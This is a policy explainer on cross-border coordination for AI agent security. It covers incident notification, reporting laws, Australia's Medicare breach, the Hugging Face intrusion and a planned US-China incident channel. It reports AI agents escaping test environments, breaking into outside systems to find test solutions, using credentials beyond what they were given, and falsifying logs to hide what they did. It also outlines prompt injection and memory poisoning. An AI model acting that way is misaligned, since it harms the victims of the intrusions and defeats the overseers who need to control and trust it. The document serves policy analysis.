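# International coordination on the security of AI agents: the gaps and what cross-border agreements could address

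## What agent security means and why it crosses borders

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or networks, with limited human supervision. Companies use them to write software, answer customers and process documents, and some consumers now let them make bookings. Agents often act on other people's computers, which can be in any country. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents under test had broken into outside systems. Governments responded with inquiries and lawsuits, each under its own law. International coordination on agent security is the attempt to handle such cases jointly. It includes warning other countries about incidents, deciding who is liable for damage, sharing knowledge of software weaknesses, identifying agents, and agreeing on tests and standards.

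### What an agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model can't log in to anything on its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and it may pause for a person's approval. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, and often to a memory. The system runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the result shapes the next step. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

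An agent's security depends largely on what the loop connects to. An agent that handles a company's invoices might have one tool for searching the accounts database and another for making payments. Its memory holds notes from earlier sessions, such as a supplier's bank details. Its credentials (passwords, access tokens, keys) show the database and the bank that a request comes from someone with permission, and its network access determines which machines it can reach. With credentials, a bad mistake by this agent can lead to a wrong payment rather than just a wrong plan. The parts also tend to come from different vendors, so no single firm has designed or inspected the whole system.

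### Three problems

An attacker may target the agent itself. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An invoice might contain instructions in white text to send all future payments to a new account. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants false facts or instructions in the agent's stored notes, so the harm may come weeks after the attack. In tool misuse, the attacker gets the agent to use a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger. The attacker doesn't have to bypass any access controls because the agent already has permission to send email.

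Deliberate misuse differs in that the agent does what its operator wants, and the operator is the intruder. On November 30, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that it had responded to numerous incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, though it did not say how many, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The attackers used software in which language models automate stages of an intrusion. In the agency's view, these programs let an attacker go after more organizations, faster, using the same techniques and exploiting the same weaknesses as before.

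In an unintended intrusion, an agent enters a system without authorization because doing so helps it finish its task, even though nobody has attacked the agent or ordered a break-in.

Agent security means protecting agents from attack and misuse, and protecting other people's systems from what agents do. Those who build and configure agents are mainly responsible for preventing prompt injection, the police deal with misuse, and whoever runs an agent needs to contain it better to prevent unintended intrusions. But all three may look much the same to the victim, who sees a stranger's software moving through its network.

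Ordinary cybersecurity overlaps with agent security, but it mostly tries to keep out people who lack permission, and it assumes that a program does what its code specifies. An agent often has valid permission, and its next action depends on text that outsiders can write. Copies of an agent also share its flaws, so all of them can fail in the same way at once, as Reid and colleagues point out. The difference is easy to overstate, though. CISA's advice against AI-driven attacks consists largely of familiar measures such as patching software promptly, granting narrow permissions, and keeping separate, protected logs.

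Model safety is about the model's own tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users or helps with dangerous requests. A model can behave well and still be part of an insecure agent, for example if someone has given it an administrator's password and an unfiltered inbox. Model safety and agent security overlap when a model's tendencies cause a breach.

### One task, five countries

A hypothetical case shows how a security incident involving an agent can cross borders. A travel agency in Brazil uses an agent to compare hotel prices. The agent runs on a rented server in Ireland, sends queries to a model that an American developer operates, and opens web pages with a browsing tool from an Indian company. It then logs in to a Japanese hotel group's reservation system with a staff password and copies guest records.

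| Party | What its records show | Who can give it orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel group, Japan (victim) | A login with a valid password from an Irish address; which guest records someone copied | Japanese police and courts can obtain the logs |
| Cloud host, Ireland | Which customer rents the server; the traffic to and from it | Irish courts can demand records; Irish police can seek to have the server shut off |
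| Travel agency, Brazil (user) | The task it gave the agent | Brazilian police can question staff and seek access to computers |
| Tool provider, India | Which account used the tool; which pages it opened | Indian authorities can demand records |
| Developer, United States | The text that went into the model and the text that came out, if the developer kept it | US courts can demand records; EU officials can demand information about the model if the developer offers it in the EU |

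The Japanese police know that there was an intrusion, but they can't compel anyone outside Japan to cooperate. They can't yet tell whether a Brazilian criminal gave the order, a web page carried an injected instruction, or the agent found the password and used it unprompted. A company in the United States has the best evidence, but it has no particular reason to look for it until someone asks. Japan would normally ask the other governments for legal assistance, and such requests commonly take months. Intruders can act much faster. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

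Powers can also overlap. If the Irish host is a subsidiary of an American company, American courts may also be able to obtain its records. EU officials can seek technical records, examine models, question a company's staff and order changes, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) explains. But those powers are for checking whether companies comply with the EU's AI Act, not for tracing one agent's path through a hotel's computers for the police in Tokyo.

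Companies face a similar problem. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. When one organization runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. When several organizations have agreed to common rules, each controls only its own agents and relies on the rules for the others. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and it is safest to distrust a stranger's agent. The Brazilian agent and the Japanese reservation system interacted in this last setting.

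### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, the company announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know whose agents they were or which model they used.

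Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately turned off. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test solutions. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delange, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

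Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, including roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reported that the agents could run their own code on 41 production servers, had full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The known losses were small relative to that access. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to such tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models. The incident also involved four accounts on four other services, by OpenAI's count, and the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

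A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have reinforced some of the behavior, because models had sometimes earned rewards for reaching a goal by unintended means. The incident was therefore a failure of model safety as well as security.

The July case is a less clear cross-border example than the hypothetical one because both companies are American, although Hugging Face has French founders and a large office in Paris. Other episodes crossed borders more clearly, including the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. But the July case does show how little a competent victim can learn from its own logs. Hugging Face had the full record of the intruder's actions and still could not name the developer, which would have been no easier if the two companies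 had been in different countries.

The federal government's first reaction was restrained. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, a White House official said in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. The states went further, and in September 25 attorneys general asked Congress for government-led investigations of incidents and for international cooperation on the pace of AI development. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state said the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).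 OpenAI itself reported these losses of control, which were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic (whose Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests) each informed the European Commission before going public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against developers of such models began on August 2. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both firms handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and formal requests for information followed. The Commission wanted to know, among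 other things, whether the breaches had affected any organization based in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Even with some of the strongest powers in the field, it still had to ask the companies this in October. On December 6 it was still assessing their replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

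### Existing rules and four kinds of gap

Some principles, guidance, standards and laws already apply to AI agents. UNESCO, the OECD and the G7 have issued broad principles, and there is practical guidance such as the advice on agents that the NSA (2026) and partner agencies released in April. Technical standards exist for security in general, but those for identifying agents are still immature. Most countries criminalize unauthorized access to computers, and government institutes test some of the leading models. International law arguably also requires states to take care over agents that others develop or deploy on their territory, according to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which concedes that enforcement depends on states and their own courts.

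A case can still fall through, and it helps to separate four ways in which this happens, because they need different repairs.

Sometimes no rule applies. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The model chiefly responsible for the incident at Hugging Face was never on the market. The Act also exempts research, and the lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, however, that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. American law may offer no clear answer on liability either, according to Johnson (2026) in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Until a regulator or court settles such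 questions, a developer can reasonably dispute that it had any obligation. Closing this gap requires a new rule or a clear statement that an existing one applies.

In other cases a rule exists but is voluntary. The agreement on responsible development that major AI companies signed with the White House is nonbinding, NPR notes, and so are the UN's norms for how states should behave online. Voluntary rules can still help. The early briefings to Brussels were useful even though the Commission did not yet have the power to fine. But when the AI Office found that the firms' documents were not detailed enough, it needed legal powers to require more.

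A third kind of gap occurs where there is a duty to report but no channel for sharing the report across borders. A report under the AI Act goes to European authorities, and the reporting duty does not require anyone to pass it on to a government outside the EU. In the hotel case, the developer might report promptly and fully to European authorities while the Japanese government received nothing. Closing this gap may not require a new duty on the developer. Governments lack a known contact in each other's administrations, a common form, and permission to share what is in it.

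Finally, the countries whose help is needed may not have joined an agreement. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime obliges its members to keep a contact point open day and night and to help one another secure electronic evidence. China and Russia have not joined. If the rented server in the hotel case were in Shenzhen, Japan could not use the convention to ask for the host's records. Better drafting won't solve this problem when a government has decided not to take part, and a small group of willing states can't make up for the absence of a country that is home to the developer or the host.

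## Notifying another country of an agent incident

Incident notification means telling an affected party or authority that a specific incident has happened. It is probably the least controversial agreement governments could make about AI agents, since any government wants to know when a foreign company's agent has broken into its systems. But when this happened to Australia in 2026, no law required the developer, OpenAI, to report it, and the news took three months to reach the prime minister.

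Under vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a website tells the people who can fix it, ideally before anyone has exploited it, and they check that the flaw is real and repair it. The recipient of an incident notification has more to do and less time. They need to save logs before the system overwrites them, change passwords, and find out what the intruder took and whether it can still get in. Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), collect cases largely from press reports. This helps researchers look for patterns but doesn't help a victim who hasn't yet found out about the incident. Crisis hotlines help governments avoid mistaking each other's accidents for attacks, and few agent incidents will ever need one.

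### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance program, Medicare, has a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics on health care. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take", according to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

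On November 23, the minister for government services tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (still June 18 in California), the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics site's server without an account or password. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the site held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail.

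Services Australia did not notice the intrusion, and neither did OpenAI at first. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12. On September 1, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles, who is also deputy prime minister. The incident did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia.

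OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on September 10. It used a generic inbox for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Staff found the email on the afternoon of Friday, September 11. They began checking whether the vulnerability was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, Information Age reported. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

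About 92 days passed between the intrusion and the prime minister's office learning of it. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling anyone in the Australian government. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the government was first told. A reporting deadline for developers would mainly have shortened the second of these periods.

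Much of the last delay came from confusing an incident notification with a vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for vulnerabilities, where staff followed the usual procedure of first testing whether the flaw existed. That procedure makes sense for a stranger's tip, but OpenAI had written in the same email that its model had already used the flaw to read internal files and create a test file on the server. Services Australia bears some of the responsibility, because a careful reader could have seen that this was an intrusion. The agency had also been warned in 2024, when an audit by the national audit office, ANAO, found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective, and it had agreed to 10 recommendations.

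The email was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A victim that trusted the email might have seen no reason to change its passwords.

### What the government's review recommended

The government commissioned a rapid review from its own departments and agencies, including Services Australia, whose handling of the email was part of the problem. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations but published neither the report nor the findings, so outsiders can't check how the review divided responsibility for the delay. The third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The fourth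 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers that come forward. These protections would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that hacked companies voluntarily give to its cyber agencies.

The Australian government plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that do not "rapidly" notify it of cyber incidents, under a law it intends to bring to parliament in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that a parliamentary committee separately asked for clear deadlines for developers that deploy frontier models and agents in Australia. OpenAI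 deploys models there, but the agent that entered the portal was part of an internal test, and the law will have to state whether it covers such tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions.

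### The same case under existing duties

Europe, California and Australia all had laws on incident reporting in the summer of 2026.

| Rule | Who must report, and what | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to tell a foreign victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None |
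| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that signed it: the harms above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | As above | None |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators in listed sectors: significant incidents affecting their own services | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or response team | Only the operator's own customers, where appropriate |
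| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, an appropriate authority | None |
| Australia, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of critical infrastructure: cyber incidents affecting it | 12 or 72 hours, depending on impact | Australian Signals Directorate | None |
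| Australia, Cyber Security Act | Larger businesses and critical infrastructure operators: ransom payments | 72 hours | Department of Home Affairs and Australian Signals Directorate | None |

Under the AI Act, OpenAI could again argue that the model was never on the market. Even if a regulator rejected that argument, the incident would probably fall below the Act's reporting threshold, because an agent that reads health statistics has not caused a death or irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

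The code of practice comes closer. This voluntary document from July 2025 describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI signed it and Meta refused. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. Counting from August 12, OpenAI would have owed a report by August 17, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia, though it could have disputed that a break-in at a statistics site was "serious". The report would have gone to the European Commission, which could have shared confidential details with Australian regulators only if it had a confidentiality arrangement with them, under Article 78 of the Act.

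NIS2 requires the organization whose services are hit to report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Services Australia was unaware of its incident for 12 weeks. Under a law like NIS2, its 24 hours would have begun only after it read OpenAI's email, so the law would not have made the first warning any faster. NIS2 also requires the national team that receives a report to inform any other EU countries the incident concerns, and that rule is worth copying. No equivalent duty covers countries outside the EU.

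SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers OpenAI's internal models as well as its public ones, but its threshold for reporting is very high. An incident counts if a loss of control or a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leads to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materializes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Published accounts of the Medicare intrusion describe none of these. If the law had applied, the report would have been due by August 27, and California could have passed it to the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments.

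Australian law requires businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours, according to the consulting firm Protiviti (2026). Other reporting duties apply to operators of critical infrastructure and to organizations that lose personal data. None of these duties covers a foreign developer whose agent breaks into an Australian system without taking personal data or demanding money.

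The main problem was who had to notify whom. Even with a 24-hour deadline, the EU or Californian rules would only have required the developer to warn authorities in Brussels or Sacramento. An agreement would do more good by requiring developers to notify the victim directly, with a copy to an authority in the victim's country, than by shortening the deadline.

### What an agreement would have to fix

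The parties would need common incident categories, and the cases of the four Australian organizations whose systems OpenAI's models used show why these are hard to define. The activity at Services Australia was clearly an intrusion. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible. A public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales returned internal logs and configuration data in response to a model's requests. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. Marles initially described the activity at the last three as "entirely normal". Categories based on what the agent did (got past a control, used a credential nobody had given it, tried and failed) would sort these cases fairly well, whereas categories based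 on harm would probably exclude all four. A developer can also apply categories based on the agent's actions in the first hours, when it rarely knows how much harm there was.

It makes more sense to start the notification deadline when a developer has good reason to think its agent was involved than to wait for confirmation, which would leave too much room for delay. A developer can always investigate a little longer, and the victim often has the logs that would settle the question. OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The first notice will be incomplete, but NIS2 already works this way, with a short warning first and details later. Kwon told parliament that OpenAI would now notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI alerted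 the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. So a deadline of two or three days looks achievable, at least for a large company with its monitoring already in place.

Each country would need a named contact, available day and night, with authority to alert other agencies. This is the easiest item on the list to set up. Services Australia's security operations center was already working around the clock, but the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Any government could publish an address for developers without waiting for an agreement. An agreement would require developers to use it, and would require the contact to tell the affected agency and the responsible ministers within a set time. The second requirement matters too, as the nine-day delay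 inside the Australian government shows.

The first notice should state clearly that an intrusion has happened, even if it also describes the flaw. It should give the time, the systems the agent reached, what it read or changed, any credentials it obtained, whether it could still have access, and someone to call. The developer should write "unknown" for anything it doesn't know, because readers can easily take "no evidence" to mean "no". The developer should also have to correct its mistakes, since a fast first notice will probably contain more errors than a slow one. OpenAI's error about credentials may have been an honest mistake.

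Confidentiality rules have to protect several interests. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. Victims want time to repair a flaw before others learn of it, and developers don't want their trade secrets circulating among foreign ministries. A reasonable rule would give the victim and its national authority full technical detail at once, and give other governments a summary without the exploit until the victim has fixed the flaw. The agreement would also need to settle whether a regulator or prosecutor may use a notice against the company that sent it.

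Near misses are harder to define, since agents try things that fail all the time. The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare mattered because the same agent broke into the Medicare site soon afterward. A notice could not have prevented the break-in, but OpenAI might have tightened its controls if someone had been reviewing failed attempts. Near misses don't need a two-day deadline, so a regular report covering many of them would be enough.

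### Singapore's pilot and the OECD's framework

On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong wanted to include near misses, and failures that governments and businesses see when they use AI models, since most safety information now comes from the developers. He argued for trying this among willing countries before building anything larger.

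The proposal fits Singapore's general position. A month earlier, one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, said that countries can share common ground on incident reporting without regulating AI in the same way, as The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reported. This seems right for notification, since two countries can use the same form and contact list even if only one of them fines companies.

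The pilot, as Wong described it, is mainly for learning from incidents so that other countries can avoid similar ones. Even if it were run very well, with careful categories and a secure database, a victim could still wait a month for its first warning. Adding a contact list and a deadline for urgent notices would take little effort, and the participants would soon find out whether it worked. They would also benefit greatly if the United States took part, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American.

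The pilot could borrow its categories from the OECD, which published definitions in 2024 and a common reporting framework in February 2025. Seven of the framework's 29 criteria for describing an incident are mandatory, including what happened and how severe it was. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly do so, which leaves room for near misses. This approach suits statistics and comparisons between countries better than urgent warnings, because the definition of an incident depends on harm. On a strict reading, the Medicare intrusion might have been only a hazard. The framework is also voluntary and doesn't cover how quickly one country should tell another.

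### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Wong compared his pilot project to international aviation, where authorities study accidents and near misses so that everyone can learn from them. Aviation has much better notification rules than AI. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its Annex 13, the country where an accident happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft is registered, where its operator is based, and where it was designed and built. Those countries can send representatives to the investigation, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents. An agreement on agents could likewise specify which countries must be notified, but other parts of the aviation system depend on conditions that may not hold for AI.

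The first of these is that somebody notices the incident. People notice a plane crash, and a pilot usually knows about a near collision, but the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for weeks by the developer and for longer by the victim. OpenAI found it only because a different incident had prompted a search. Late detection is the most serious objection to relying on deadlines, because a deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to look. An agreement could address this by requiring developers to keep agents' logs for a minimum period and search them regularly for unauthorized access. This is feasible for the largest companies. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, and OpenAI now has real-time alarms for unauthorized internet activity during training. It is less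 clear whether a small company could afford this or would choose to do it.

In aviation, the country with the wreckage notifies the manufacturer's country. With agents, notice also has to go in the opposite direction, and the first notice has to come from the developer's side, because the developer may be the only party that knows anything has happened. Investigators can use an aircraft's registration marks to find out whom to call, but an unknown agent in a server's logs has no comparable identifier, as Hugging Face found in July.

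Aviation also partly separates learning from punishment. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within 10 days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. AI developers have little such protection. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures about losing control of agents, so lawyers may advise other developers to disclose less. Australia's review recommended exploring both protections for companies that report and a possible new offence for those that fail to prevent harm.

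The best answer to the liability objection is probably to bar prosecutors and plaintiffs from using a timely notice as evidence, while still letting them bring a case with evidence they find themselves. A company that hid an incident would get no protection. Some critics will find this too generous to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it does have a drawback, because prosecutors sometimes first learn of a case from the notice. But without notices like the one in the Medicare incident, there may be no case at all, since Services Australia did not know that anything had happened.

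Investigators of air accidents can usually recover flight recorders, which work in much the same way on every airliner. The equivalent records for an agent are stored on the developer's computers, in whatever format the developer chose, possibly in another country. Australia has a body that resembles an accident investigator, the independent Cyber Incident Review Board, established by the Cyber Security Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The Act prohibits disclosure of the board's draft reports. Such a board could study an agent incident without deciding who was to blame. For an incident like the one in June, though, it would depend on a Californian company's logs, and an agreement would have to give it a way to get them.

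Sharing the details of an incident is riskier for AI than for aviation. A detailed account of an intrusion can help someone carry out another, whereas an accident report on a faulty rudder rarely helps anyone bring down another plane. The account might also reveal how a developer trains and tests its models. Telling the victim first, and everyone else after the flaw is fixed, removes most of the risk of helping attackers. Other governments need to know what the agent did, which controls failed and whether other agents might do the same, but they seldom need to know how the model was built, so a notice can usually leave that out.

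Over-reporting is also a risk. If every odd action by an agent counted as a near miss, the contact points would get more reports than they could handle. Services Australia needed four days to confirm a single email. NASA's system handles tens of thousands of reports a year, but it has a permanent staff of analysts and decades of practice, and most of the reports don't need immediate action. This is a good reason to separate urgent notices from near-miss reports and to reserve urgent notices for cases where an agent got, or may have gotten, into someone else's system. OpenAI's disclosures so far suggest dozens of cases a year from one large developer, which is manageable, but that number could rise quickly as companies run more agents.

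Countries can also enforce aviation's rules to some extent, by refusing to let an aircraft land if it doesn't meet the international minimum standards. They have no equivalent way to keep out AI agents, since an agent can reach an Australian server even if its developer has never done business in Australia. The nearest substitute is to restrict access to the market. Australia could make prompt notification a condition of selling AI services there, and a developer like OpenAI, which is helping to build a large data center outside Sydney, would have good reason to comply. A developer with no Australian customers would have no such reason unless its own government required it to notify foreign victims.

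## Crisis communication between rival governments

Nobody in the Australian government seems to have suspected that the United States had attacked Medicare. If the same agent had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing would have had to consider whether it was a US attack. A crisis channel lets governments communicate in such situations. Its messages are for the people deciding whether to retaliate, rather than the technical staff who usually receive incident notifications. The sender has to speak for a government and mainly needs to explain intent, telling the other side that the intrusion was an accident, that no official ordered it, and that the developer is stopping it. The channel has to work even when relations are at their worst.

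### How an accident could look like an attack

An agent breaking into a network leaves much the same traces as a state's hackers, such as stolen passwords, exploited flaws and movement from one machine to the next. Investigators often treat attempts to hide as a sign of intent, but agents also try to hide. The nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

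An intrusion is more likely to look hostile when it hits a power or water system, because states enter each other's systems in peacetime so that they can disrupt them in a war. The United States has accused China of this since 2023, and in 2025 China accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's national time. A Chinese power company that found an intruder coming from American servers would therefore already have reason to suspect the US government.

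Researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on November 15, 2026, that it is unclear how the United States or China would assure the other that it was not attacking if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

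The risk is easy to exaggerate. Governments have discovered many foreign intrusions and have mostly responded with protests, indictments, sanctions or intrusions of their own. Normally, the discovery of an American AI agent in a Chinese power network would probably lead to an angry statement. It would be more dangerous during a standoff over Taiwan, when an intrusion into the grid could look like the start of a war and officials might have only hours to decide how to respond.

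### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During a visit to Beijing in May 2026, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At talks with Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

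The leaders accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government has said which channel it would use if an AI agent entered a military network.

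Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel on November 10, in remarks prepared for a New York audience. Either government would use it to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the wider dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, and he said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these topics.

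The Shenzhen meetings of November 18 and 19 added little about the incident channel. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. Trump said minimal safeguards would be good. When reporters asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

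The following week, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Such an agreement would go further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel was working. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

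### What the agreement leaves open

The White House fact sheet from September does not say what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other online resources was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he instead expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

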